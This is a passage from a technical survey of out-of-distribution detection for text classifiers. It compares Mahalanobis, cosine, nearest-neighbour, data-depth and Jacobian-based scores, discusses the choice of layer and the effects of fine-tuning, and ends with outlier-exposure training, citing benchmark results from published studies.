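The remaining errors were mostly on requests close in meaning to a supported intent. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". Some errors came from the dataset, which labels a request for today's weather forecast as out of scope even though weather is a supported intent.

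### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The plain score adds up contributions from every direction, including those that don't help identify outliers. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examined this problem in a test with similar-looking images. The outliers were clearly farther out than familiar images only in the 120 directions where the training data varied most. Both groups had similar distances in the other directions, which still contributed much of the total and made the outliers harder to distinguish.

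Their remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training vectors, ignoring class labels, and subtract an input's squared distance to this Gaussian from its squared distance to each class. The smallest difference is the score. Directions in which the classes look like the training set as a whole add almost the same amount to both distances, so their contributions mostly cancel. This raised the AUROC in the image test from 75% to 81%.

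The relative score raised detection performance on CLINC150 from the plain score's 75.5% to 92.0% when BERT's vectors were taken before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the plain score reached 97.9% and the relative score 97.6%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative features, leaving little for the relative score to cancel. That would also reconcile their account with that of Podolskiy and colleagues, who found the useful signal in low-variance directions, but only in a fine-tuned transformer.

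The subtraction can also remove useful evidence. In the two-class example, the training set as a whole has mean (3, 0) and variances of 13 and 0.25. The point (0, 2) has a squared distance of 9/13 + 16 = 16.7 from that mean and 16 from its nearest class, so its relative score is −0.7, the same as for the typical text at (0, 0). The point (3, 0), halfway between the classes, has the highest score of the three, at 2.25. A relative score suits near outliers that resemble no single class, but it can miss text that is strange in a way unrelated to the labels. A builder who expects both kinds could compute both the relative score and the distance to the nearest class, since they use the same vectors.

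### Too few texts for a covariance matrix

A symmetric 768 × 768 covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and new services often have only a handful of examples per intent, which is too few to estimate them. A set of n vectors can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so 60 training texts leave at least 709 of the 768 directions with a measured variance of zero, and the matrix has no inverse. A common substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives those directions no weight, so a text that differs from the training data only in those directions gets an outlier score of zero.

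Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested whether poor detection with few training examples was due to the encoder or the covariance estimate. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five texts for each of ROSTD's 12 intents, then estimated the covariance from different numbers of texts. The AUROC rose from 85.0% with the original 60 texts to 98.9% with about 30,000, and most of the gain came from the first 400. A model fine-tuned on all the training texts reached 99.8%, so the encoder had learned good features from very few examples.

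Builders without more labelled texts can shrink the covariance matrix S towards a multiple of the identity matrix I. They replace S with (1 − α)S + αmI, where m is the average variance and α is between 0 and 1. For example, if the measured variances are 4 and 0, then m is 2, and setting α to 0.1 changes the variances to 3.8 and 0.2. The point (0, 2) scores 0 with the pseudoinverse but 4/0.2 = 20 with shrinkage.

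Talur and colleagues used α = 0.1 throughout. They also tried the Ledoit–Wolf formula, which chooses α from the data, and a diagonal matrix that ignores correlations. All three methods gave similar results. The table shows average AUROCs over 20 runs with five texts per class.

| In-distribution text | Training texts | Mahalanobis, no repair | Mahalanobis, shrinkage | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
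| ROSTD, 3 broad classes | 15 | 71.4% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 76.6% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 85.1% | 94.4% | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 94.1% | 95.0% |

Without shrinkage, Mahalanobis distance was far worse than MSP on the three smaller training sets. With shrinkage, it beat energy on those sets by only 0.5 to 1.5 points, while results typically varied by about three points or more between runs. For a service with five examples per class, energy is nearly as good and doesn't require a covariance matrix.

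Another option is the marginal Mahalanobis distance, which uses one mean and one covariance for the whole training set. Podolskiy and colleagues found it less sensitive to reductions in training data. It needs no class labels, so a builder could estimate the mean and covariance from unlabelled requests if they are all in scope.

Unusual training texts can also distort the covariance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), a study of image models, points out that unusual training examples stretch the covariance towards regions where outliers lie. Suppose 99 training vectors have a variance of 0.25 in the second coordinate, and one mislabelled text lies at (0, 10). That text raises the variance to about 1.24, which lowers the squared distance of (0, 2) from 16 to about 3. Inspecting the training texts with the largest distances before fitting the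 final matrix is an easy precaution.

### Nearest neighbours

Mahalanobis distance also assumes that each class forms a single cluster. Suppose half of a class's vectors lie near −5 on some axis and half near 5. Their mean is 0, so an outlier at 0 gets the lowest possible score even though no training vector is near it. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem by measuring the distance from a new text's vector to its k-th nearest training vector, which is about 5 in this example. This method doesn't require class labels or estimates of means and covariance, but it does require choosing k and storing all the training vectors.

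In the benchmark by Baran and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour score had the highest AUROC of eight methods on every outlier set they paired with news headlines. On headlines about unseen subjects, it reached 80.1%, compared with 77.6% for the energy score. The lead was larger on tweets, 92.9% to 84.8%, and on nonsense headlines made of familiar words, 67.6% to 60.1%. The benchmark left out Mahalanobis distance, so its results support the nearest-neighbour score over confidence scores but not over other distance scores.

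A compromise is to split each class into a few clusters. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) do this in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*. They take vectors of 384 numbers from MiniLM, a small encoder they leave unchanged, and find two cluster centres per intent. They estimate separate variances for each cluster but ignore correlations, which avoids inverting a full covariance matrix estimated from a few dozen texts. The score is the distance to a centre divided by that cluster's typical radius, so text can be farther from the centre of a wide cluster and still be accepted.

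With half of the intents held out as outliers, this method detected out-of-scope requests in Banking77, the dataset of 77 banking intents, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 88.2%. The best of seven older methods scored 79.9%. On CLINC150 the gap was narrower, at 92.0% against 90.1%. However, Xu and colleagues used some out-of-scope examples to set the width of the boundaries.

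### Cosine scores

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. A cosine score is one minus the highest similarity between a new text and either the class means or the individual training texts. When all vectors have length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between two of them equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so both measures give the same nearest neighbours. *Trust The Typical* (2026) used cosine distance in this way when it adapted nearest-neighbour detectors from images to text embeddings. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes Mahalanobis++, a similar variant of Mahalanobis distance that rescales every vector to length 1 before computing the means and covariance.

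Cosine similarity works poorly when one direction dominates every vector. The vectors (100, 3) and (100, −3) have opposite second coordinates, but their cosine similarity is 0.998. Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem because it subtracts the class mean, which cancels out a coordinate that is always near 100.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that BERT-style encoders give even unrelated texts embeddings that point in similar directions, and that large language models don't. They tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. When SST-2 was the in-distribution text and the outliers were very different from it, cosine and Mahalanobis scores both had AUROCs of about 99% at every model size. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) casts doubt on the claim about large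 language models, citing evidence that single dimensions in them can reach values in the thousands. Builders can check their own encoder by computing cosine similarities between random pairs of unrelated texts. If nearly all are close to 1, subtracting the mean embedding before scoring may help.

Cosine's clearest advantage over Mahalanobis distance is with tiny training sets. After fine-tuning on one SST-2 example per class, Liu, Zhan and colleagues got an AUROC of 95.4% with cosine and exactly 50% with Mahalanobis distance. Subtracting the class mean from a class's only example leaves zero, so the covariance matrix is all zeros and the distance can't rank texts, which would explain the 50%.

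Storage is rarely a problem for a small classifier. The figures below are for a training set the size of CLINC150's (15,000 texts in 150 classes) and vectors of 768 four-byte numbers.

| Score | Class labels needed | What the builder stores | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to class means | Yes | 150 means | 0.5 MB |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | 150 means, one inverse matrix | 2.8 MB |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Yes | 151 means, two inverse matrices | 5.2 MB |
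| Nearest neighbour, Euclidean or cosine | No | All 15,000 vectors | 46 MB |

The differences in memory and computation grow with scale. For a million training texts, nearest-neighbour scoring would need about 16 GB to store vectors of 4,096 numbers, the size used in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The inverse matrix for Mahalanobis scoring would take 67 MB. An exact neighbour search also has to compare each new text with all million vectors. In the SCOPE tests, Mahalanobis scoring added 0.4 milliseconds to a model run of 9.6 milliseconds, and cosine scoring added 0.2 milliseconds.

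### Distance scores on Llama 2

In the SCOPE tests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Li and colleagues compared these scores with a trained readout, a logistic regression that learns to separate in-distribution vectors from the vectors of example outliers. The table gives AUROCs.

| In-distribution text | Mahalanobis | Cosine | MSP | Trained readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film-review sentences | 99.9% | 99.6% | 63.6% | 100% |
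| 20 Newsgroups posts | 99.97% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 98.6% |
| CLINC150, banking | 79.9% | 53.4% | 89.0% | 99.99% |
| CLINC150, travel | 86.1% | 63.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Banking77, 38 supported intents | 67.1% | 41.8% | 46.8% | 95.8% |

Mahalanobis distance easily beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) on far outliers, but MSP was better on the two CLINC150 domains. The cosine figure for Banking77 may be a copying error.

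The CLINC150 results conflict with earlier ones from Liu, Zhan and colleagues, in which Mahalanobis distance did better than MSP. On intents from the banking domain, their 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had AUROCs of 89.6% with Mahalanobis distance and 72.0% with MSP. Their MSP used only the first token of each label name, and the two studies also used different generations of the model. For near outliers, the choice between confidence and distance seems to depend on such details, so a builder has to test both. Model size also mattered in the study by Liu, Zhan and colleagues, where the 65-billion-parameter model reached 95.1% with Mahalanobis distance.

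The trained readout has the best figure in four of the five rows, but it had the advantage of training on example outliers. On Banking77, these came from the training portion of the unsupported side, so they seem to cover the same 39 intents as the test outliers. The 95.8% therefore measures how well the readout recognises kinds of unsupported request that it has already seen, and is weak evidence of how well it would recognise new kinds. On SST-2, the example outliers differed more from the test outliers, since the examples were inference sentences and the test used translation sentences.

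A further analysis in the same paper makes the banking figure harder to trust. In that analysis, a linear readout at the selected layer had an AUROC of only 45% on the banking split, compared with 70% for Mahalanobis distance. Until the discrepancy is explained, neither readout figure is reliable enough to plan around.

In that analysis, Li and colleagues also used another language model to reword 500 supported banking requests without changing their intent. With the threshold set to reject about 5% of ordinary supported requests, Mahalanobis distance rejected essentially all of the reworded requests but only 18% of those with unsupported intents. A nearest-neighbour score rejected 73% of the reworded requests and 9% of the unsupported ones. Both scores responded more to a change of style than to a change of intent. A detector like this could reject messages that customers draft with an AI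 assistant, while accepting most of the requests it should reject.

### Simple detectors and deep ones

Many published detectors train another neural network on the encoder's vectors. In *TEXT-ADBENCH*, a benchmark first released in 2025, Xiao and Fan (2026) tested whether the extra network is worthwhile. They combined ten detectors with 33 kinds of text embedding on 12 datasets, fitting each detector to normal texts without class labels. The detectors include nearest neighbours and several other simple methods, but not Mahalanobis distance. Three are neural, and the strongest of these is an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild normal vectors and treats a large rebuilding error as the sign of an outlier.

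With the best embedding for each dataset, nearest neighbours had an average AUROC of 90.7%. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, had 89.7%, and the autoencoder had 89.5%. These averages are optimistic, because a developer without labelled outliers can't tell which embedding will be best. Averaged over all embeddings, the autoencoder had 78.9% and nearest neighbours had 77.7%. The choice of embedding mattered much more than the choice between these detectors. For example, nearest neighbours averaged only 69.8% with BERT's vectors.

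The detectors performed worst when the outliers differed from normal text in sentiment but not in subject. With positive IMDB film reviews as normal text and negative ones as outliers, the nearest-neighbour detector scored 73.4% with the best embedding and averaged 56.8% across all embeddings. Both kinds of review use much the same vocabulary to discuss films, so their vectors lie close together.

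Xiao and Fan also prompted language models with 100 normal texts and had them rate how abnormal each new text was. Mistral 7B reached 73.1% on the IMDB task and 82.1% on the equivalent SST-2 task. Nearest neighbours on embeddings from the same model family reached about 54% on both, in a smaller experiment with 1,000 training texts. Across all 12 datasets, however, nearest neighbours did better, averaging 79.2% against 55.9% for prompting. Mistral 7B dates from 2023, and current models may do much better from a prompt, but prompting them takes more computation per text than calculating distances.

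## Choosing the layer and deciding whether to fine-tune

A distance score needs one vector per text, but a transformer computes one per token at each layer. For a 20-token review, a 12-layer encoder computes 240 vectors, and the builder can use one of them or average several. The builder can also choose between the original pretrained encoder and the classifier's encoder, which its developers fine-tuned on the labels. This choice can make the same score nearly perfect or useless at detecting the same outliers.

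### From many vectors to one

Detectors usually use the vector at the opening marker, because the classifier's head takes it as input. The main alternative is to average the vectors of all the tokens. Uppaal and colleagues compared the two in RoBERTa without fine-tuning, using 20 Newsgroups posts as in-distribution text and seven other datasets as outliers. The results were almost identical, but both methods detected nearly every outlier, so the test was too easy to reveal much difference.

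Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) used harder outliers in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. They report the miss rate, which is the share of outliers missed when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution text. With a Mahalanobis score on unmodified RoBERTa, averaging the last layer's tokens lowered the miss rate from 70.7% to 56.4% on unseen classes but raised it from 29.9% to 36.1% on text from a new source.

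RoBERTa's classification head has a layer before the logits, and a detector can use the vector from before or after that layer. Uppaal and colleagues got better results with the earlier vector when the outliers came from a new source. For example, with a fine-tuned encoder and RTE sentence pairs as outliers, the miss rate was 28.5% with the earlier vector and 37.3% with the later one. If the encoder hasn't been fine-tuned, only the earlier vector is usable, because the head's weights are still random.

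The choice of layer matters because fine-tuning affects some layers more than others. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) measured how far fine-tuning moved the training texts' vectors and found much larger movements in the upper layers (*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*). Lower layers mostly represent word forms and syntax, which are useful for many tasks. The last layer is therefore the most specialised for the labels and may have lost other signs that a text is unusual.

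Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) show how much these choices can matter with a small test in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 film-review sentences and used Mahalanobis distance to detect newsgroup posts.

| Tokens used | Layers used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | Last | 90.5% |
| Average of all tokens | Last | 93.2% |
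| Opening marker | Average of all 12 | 94.3% |
| Average of all tokens | Average of first and last | 98.7% |
| Average of all tokens | Average of all 12 | 99.99% |

### What fine-tuning does to the vectors

Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa's vectors for newsgroup posts form a single cluster. Uppaal and colleagues measured an average angle of 1.5° between class means and 4.3° between a post and its own class mean, so the classes overlapped almost completely. After one epoch of fine-tuning (one pass through the training data), the class means were 91° apart and posts were about 20° from their own class mean, so the classes formed separate clusters, much like the intent clusters Podolskiy and colleagues found in CLINC150.

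Fine-tuning helps when an outlier belongs to an unseen class but comes from the same source as the training data. The original encoder places such an outlier in the same clump as the training data, while the fine-tuned encoder can place it in the space between class clusters. Fine-tuning can make text from another source harder to detect, because the original encoder already places it outside the clump and fine-tuning can move it close to the class clusters.

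To study what fine-tuning discards, Chen and colleagues (2023) saved copies of RoBERTa while fine-tuning it on SST-2. They then trained small classifiers on each copy's vectors to predict the sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words were in the wrong order. As fine-tuning went on, sentiment accuracy rose, but accuracy on both of these tasks fell, as did the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews. Neither fact is needed for the sentiment label, so the usual training loss does nothing to preserve it, and a distance score can't use information that the encoder has discarded.

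That evidence is only a correlation, but another experiment supports the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained the head first and then the whole model, which disturbs the pretrained features less. The miss rate on new sources fell from 81.0% to 60.3%, although the rate on unseen classes rose from 33.9% to 41.6%.

Stopping early is a simpler way to limit the damage from fine-tuning. When Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on IMDB, accuracy rose only from 93.8% after one epoch to 93.9% after ten, while the share of SST-2 outliers the model missed rose from 25% to 62%. Longer training was easier to justify on 20 Newsgroups, where accuracy rose from 79% to 86% and the AUROC for detecting RTE text fell only from 96.1% to 94.5%. MSP improved over the same ten epochs, from 75.7% to 83.3%, so the best stopping point depends on the score.

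Colombo, Gomes and colleagues also found that longer training usually hurt detection (*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, 2022). The one exception was last-layer Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa, the same combination that got worse in Uppaal and colleagues' tests. A builder should therefore save several checkpoints and compare them.

Training only a head on a frozen encoder is rarely a good substitute for full fine-tuning. On 20 Newsgroups, Uppaal and colleagues got 61% accuracy that way after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. Keeping the original encoder for detection therefore usually means running it alongside the fine-tuned classifier.

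### New sources and new classes

Uppaal and colleagues called unmodified encoders "near perfect" for detecting a change of domain. With newsgroup posts as in-distribution text, Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa without fine-tuning missed 1.2% of IMDB reviews and none of the outliers from six other datasets, including RTE. The best fine-tuned version missed 24.8% of the RTE outliers.

The ranking reversed when the supported and unsupported classes were both HuffPost news categories. Fine-tuning the encoder raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 55.0% to 87.7% and that of the nearest-neighbour score from 81.6% to 92.5%. The nearest-neighbour result before fine-tuning shows that the original vectors contained some information about the new classes, which Mahalanobis distance used poorly.

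In 2023 Chen and colleagues found the same reversal across eight pairings. Their table of miss rates also shows how much the datasets differ.

| In-distribution text | Outlier text | Unmodified RoBERTa | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film-review sentences | IMDB film reviews | 0.01% | 91.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film-review sentences | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Tweets, labelled for toxicity | Wikipedia comments | 44.4% | 88.5% |
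| Wikipedia comments, labelled for toxicity | Tweets | 73.7% | 96.3% |
| HuffPost news | Unseen categories | 90.1% | 58.2% |
| AG News | Unseen categories | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| ROSTD requests | Out-of-scope requests | 31.3% | 1.1% |
| CLINC150 requests | Out-of-scope requests | 73.3% | 12.3% |

The first four rows show background shift, and the other four show semantic shift. The two studies therefore agree that unmodified encoders are better at detecting new sources and fine-tuned ones are better at detecting new classes. Llama 2, also without fine-tuning, followed the same pattern in the SCOPE tests, where Mahalanobis distance detected far outliers very well but unsupported banking requests badly.

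"Near perfect" overstates how well the unmodified encoder detects outliers in general. IMDB reviews average about 230 tokens and SST-2 sentences about 19, so a word count would separate most of them. On the toxicity datasets, the encoder missed between 44% and 74% of outliers. The miss rate also depends on the model. Averaged over the four background shifts, it was 29.9% for RoBERTa-base, 58.7% for RoBERTa-large and 60.6% for BERT.

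### Tightening the class clusters

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, changed how fine-tuning arranges the vectors by adding a second loss to the usual classification loss. This loss is computed on pairs of texts in each training batch. It pulls texts of the same class together and pushes texts of different classes apart until their squared distance exceeds a margin, which is the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class in that batch. If same-class pairs have squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, the margin is 9, so a different-class pair at 5 incurs a penalty of 4 and one at 12 incurs none.

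Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa on four datasets and tested it on text from other tasks. Their extra loss cut the average miss rate of Mahalanobis distance from 7.3% to 1.7%, with almost no change in classification accuracy. A standard contrastive loss raised the miss rate to 10.5%. They explain that the standard loss provides almost no training signal once the classes are moderately far apart, while theirs keeps enlarging the gap.

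These outliers differed from the training data in source and subject. When Zhou and colleagues instead held out one newsgroup as the unseen class, AUROC rose only from 77.2% to 78.5%. This is a weak result for a method meant to leave room for unknown classes.

Later results with this loss were also weaker. Zhou and colleagues reported an average miss rate of 2.0% for the base version of RoBERTa with their loss. In 2022, Chen and colleagues got 12.5% with the same model and training datasets and a similar set of outliers. Their miss rate without the extra loss was also higher than Zhou and colleagues' (17.4% against 9.3%), so differences in training or testing probably explain part of the gap. On the eight pairings above, the extra loss lowered the average miss rate for new sources from 81.0% to 51.7%, but raised it for unseen classes from 33.9% to 37.6%.

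### Combining two encoders

The GNOME score (Chen et al., 2023) combines Mahalanobis distances from the pre-trained and fine-tuned encoders. It puts the two distances on a common scale, then averages them. The scaling subtracts the mean distance of held-out in-distribution texts and divides by the standard deviation of those texts' distances.

Suppose those texts have a mean distance of 700 and a standard deviation of 100 in the original encoder, and a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the fine-tuned one. A restaurant review with distances of 1,200 and 52 gets standardised values of 5 and 0.2, which average 2.6. A text from an unseen class, with distances of 720 and 100, gets 0.2 and 5, which also average 2.6. Averaging the raw distances would give 626 for the review but 410 for the text from the unseen class. Familiar texts average 375 and often vary by about 50, so the text from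 the unseen class would look ordinary.

GNOME's average miss rate was 36.9% on new sources and 36.1% on unseen classes. In each case, this was slightly higher than the better encoder's rate but far lower than the other encoder's. The gain comes from combining different versions of the encoder, since averaging the distances from five fine-tuned models still left a miss rate of 80.6% on new sources. GNOME requires a second encoder run for every text.

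### Averaging every token and layer

Using the other layers of the fine-tuned encoder takes less computation and can recover information the last layer has lost. Avg-Avg, the method in the last row of the film-review table, averages the token vectors within each layer, averages the resulting vectors across layers, and then computes Mahalanobis distance as usual. The classifier has already computed the token vectors in every layer, so Avg-Avg doesn't need a second run.

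Chen and colleagues (2022) used the same four training datasets as Zhou and colleagues and found that Avg-Avg lowered the average miss rate from 17.4% to 3.1%. Averaging only the last layer's tokens gave 14.8%, and averaging only the opening-marker vectors across layers gave 13.3%. The exact choice of layers mattered little. In a test with SST-2, results levelled off once the average included more than four layers, and the best selection found by searching the test data was only 0.3 AUROC points better than using all the layers.

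Most of the improvement was in detecting background shift. With SST-2 as training data, the AUROC rose from 69.9% to 97.6% for IMDB reviews and from 75.5% to 82.3% for product reviews. For unseen news categories and CLINC150's out-of-scope requests, it rose by less than half a point. Small classifiers could recover sentence length from the averaged vectors with 91% accuracy, compared with 49% from the last layer's opening marker. Some of the gain on IMDB may therefore come from the difference in length between its reviews and SST-2's sentences, so the product-review result is a safer estimate of the gain a builder can expect.

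Avg-Avg also had a lower average miss rate than GNOME (6.0% versus 13.0%) when SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups classifiers were tested on text from other tasks. The results come from separate studies, but their baseline figures match to two decimal places. Avg-Avg is the better starting point for builders who can run only one encoder, although these tests didn't include the difficult toxicity datasets.

### Depth instead of distance

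TRUSTED, the detector by Colombo and colleagues, also averages vectors across layers, but replaces Mahalanobis distance with a data-depth score. Data depth measures how central a point is among a set of other points. TRUSTED compares a new text with the training texts that have the same predicted label, in three steps:

1. Choose many random directions and project all the vectors onto each one, which reduces every text to a single number per direction.
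2. For each direction, find the share of training texts on either side of the new text, and keep the smaller share.
3. Average these shares. A low average marks the text as an outlier.

Suppose 40 of 100 training texts lie below the new text in one direction and 60 lie above it. The smaller share is 0.40. If only 2 lie below it in another direction, the smaller share there is 0.02, and the average of the two shares is 0.21. The score needs no covariance matrix and doesn't assume that the training texts are normally distributed. However, a text beyond all the training texts in some direction scores 0 there, whether it is just outside them or far away.

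Colombo and colleagues tested DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa with different random seeds and training lengths. TRUSTED had an average AUROC of 97.0%, compared with 93.8% for Mahalanobis distance on the last layer. Its advantage was largest when the training data was SST-2 (93.8% against 86.3%), but Mahalanobis distance was better on TREC, a dataset of questions labeled by answer type (99.0% against 97.6%).

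Averaging across layers lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 93.8% to 81.2% in these tests, which conflicts with the Avg-Avg study. Colombo and colleagues suggest that averaged vectors don't fit the Gaussian assumption, but that doesn't explain why averaging worked well for Chen and colleagues. Implementation details may explain the difference, so a builder should compare the averaged vectors with the last layer before relying on averaging.

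### Smoothness between layers

Distance and depth scores need training texts for comparison, and developers who publish a classifier often don't publish its training data. BLOOD needs only the model's weights. It measures how sharply a layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. Jelenić and colleagues, who developed the method, reasoned that training reduces this sharpness for text like the training data and has less effect on it for other text.

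BLOOD uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that records how much each output number changes for a tiny change in each input number. It squares all the entries and adds them up, and a higher total suggests an outlier. If the entries are 0.5, 0, 0 and 1, the total is 1.25. With vectors of 768 numbers, the matrix has 589,824 entries, so BLOOD estimates the total without computing them all. It draws random vectors v and w, computes (wᵀJv)², and averages the results over 50 draws.

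Jelenić and colleagues tested RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another pretrained transformer, on eight classification datasets, using sentences from a large general corpus as outliers. BLOOD usually detected outliers best when computed on the transition into the last layer. With ELECTRA on a patent dataset, its AUROC was 96.7%, compared with 78.6% for MSP. With RoBERTa on AG News, MSP did better, with 73.6% compared with BLOOD's 62.0%. Mahalanobis distance, which uses training data, beat BLOOD in 15 of the 16 model-dataset pairs.

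BLOOD seems to work better when the classification task is hard. Reducing the patent dataset to two classes lowered BLOOD's AUROC with RoBERTa from 89.5% to 79.7%, while MSP's rose from 70.2% to 89.7%. BLOOD also does relatively well on background shift. When RoBERTa was trained on SST-2 and the outliers were Yelp reviews, BLOOD scored 62.7% and Mahalanobis distance scored 59.4%, though neither score is good enough to rely on. Mahalanobis distance did better on unseen newsgroup topics, with 72.0% compared to BLOOD's 61.6%.

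### Pooling that keeps unusual tokens

Averaging token vectors can hide an outlier even when every token in it is unusual. Suppose each familiar text has token vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while an outlier has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average is (0, 0) in every case, so any score based only on the average is the same for the outlier as for the familiar texts.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. It learns a query vector from in-distribution text and gives more weight to tokens that point in the same direction. With a query of (1, 1), the dot products for the familiar text are 2 and −2. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and the weighted average of the dot products is 1.93. The outlier's dot products are both 0, so its weighted average is 0. The squared difference,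 about 3.7, separates the two texts. The full method sums such differences over many queries. It reduces to Mahalanobis distance on the plain average when all tokens have equal weight and there are as many queries as dimensions.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this method on a model that summarises BBC news. The average miss rate over four outlier datasets was 4.7%, compared with 27.8% for the best older method and 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance. For an English–French translation model, the miss rate fell only from 80.3% to 75.3% when both methods used the encoder's vectors. These tests didn't include text classifiers. The method could help a classifier of long documents, where averaging might hide a few strange sentences, but a builder would have to confirm that.

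### Features that follow one another across layers

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, look for unusual sequences of features as a text passes through a large language model. They get these features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The nonzero numbers are the features, and they often correspond to recognisable concepts or patterns in the text.

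At each layer of Google's Gemma 2, the method averages the features over all tokens, removes those common in any text, and keeps the ten strongest. It then counts, in texts the service should handle, how often each feature follows another from one layer to the next. A request with many rare transitions gets a high outlier score. The method requires no fine-tuning or example outliers, but it requires an autoencoder for every layer used.

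In a simplified version of the test, Shaheen and Mendelson checked only which features or transitions had appeared in familiar texts. The average AUROC over 12 pairings was 84.5% for single features and 91.6% for transitions between two layers. Following features across three layers did not improve it further. The full method performed poorly on CLINC150 with the smaller Gemma model, which Shaheen and Mendelson attribute to features too coarse to distinguish the dataset's 150 intents. The method's advantage over a distance score is that a reviewer can look up the features that led to a text being flagged.

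### Choosing by expected shift, access and compute

The type of outlier matters most. A builder who expects unsupported requests in the users' normal style should start with the fine-tuned encoder, while one who expects new genres or sources needs the original encoder or the earlier layers.

Detecting text from a new source is useful mainly when the classifier often mislabels that text. In their 2023 study, Chen and colleagues argue for flagging it because accuracy often drops and mistakes can have serious consequences.

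| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Encoder runs per text |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen classes from a familiar source | Last layer of the fine-tuned encoder | 1 |
| New sources or genres | Last layer of the unmodified encoder | 2, including the classifier's |
| Either kind, with limited compute | Fine-tuned encoder, averaged over all tokens and layers | 1 |
| Either kind, with room for a second run | GNOME | 2 |
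| Weights available, but no in-distribution text | BLOOD, compared with MSP and energy | 1, plus the Jacobian estimates |
| Hosted classifier that returns only probabilities | MSP, or distance in a separate open encoder | 0 or 1, besides the hosted call |

The first four options and the separate open encoder require in-distribution texts to fit the distance score. When the original training data is unavailable, a builder may be able to collect suitable texts from normal use. This is usually worth trying before BLOOD, because Mahalanobis distance often beat it. With a hosted classifier, a builder can use the separate encoder to detect that a request looks unfamiliar, but not to learn how the hosted model processed it.

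## Using Wikipedia, BookCorpus and other corpora as outlier text

Most of the detectors described so far learn only from in-distribution text. Developers can also get plenty of text from outside the training distribution from public corpora. They can use it to train a classifier to assign low confidence to unfamiliar input, or to test how many outliers a detector catches. Lang and colleagues first divide detection methods by whether they train on outlier text.

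### Keeping training and test outliers apart

Suppose someone trains a film-review classifier to give low-confidence predictions on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, then tests it as an outlier detector on 1,000 other Wikipedia sentences. Sentences from one source share its style and formatting, so a good result would show that the classifier can detect Wikipedia text, but not that it can detect other outliers, such as a post about motorcycles. The test outliers have to come from sources not used in training.

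Using outlier text to choose a detector's settings also counts as training on it. Larson and colleagues split their 1,200 out-of-scope queries into 100 for training, 100 for choosing settings and 1,000 for testing, and kept all queries written for the same crowdsourcing prompt in the same part. Hofmann and colleagues were less strict in the AP-OOD experiments described earlier. Their detector learned only from in-distribution text, but they chose its settings using an auxiliary outlier corpus, so the results still depended on having some outliers.

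### The outlier exposure loss

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced the standard way to train on such text. They add a term to the usual classification loss:

loss = −log p_y(x) + λ × [−(1/K) Σ log pₖ(x′)]

The first term is the ordinary loss for a training text x with correct label y, and it falls as the probability of that label rises. The term in square brackets applies to an unlabelled text x′ from the auxiliary outlier corpus. It is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the K labels and the classifier's probabilities, and it reaches its minimum, log K, when the classifier gives every label the same probability. The weight λ controls how much the outliers count, and was 1 in the text experiments. Training averages both terms over many texts.

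For example, suppose a sentiment classifier gives a positive film review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and gives a Wikipedia sentence probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for the two classes. The review contributes 0.05 to the loss and the Wikipedia sentence contributes 2.31. If further training changes the Wikipedia sentence's probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, its contribution falls to 0.71, close to the minimum of 0.69. After training, the builder can score new texts with MSP as before, with no extra computation.

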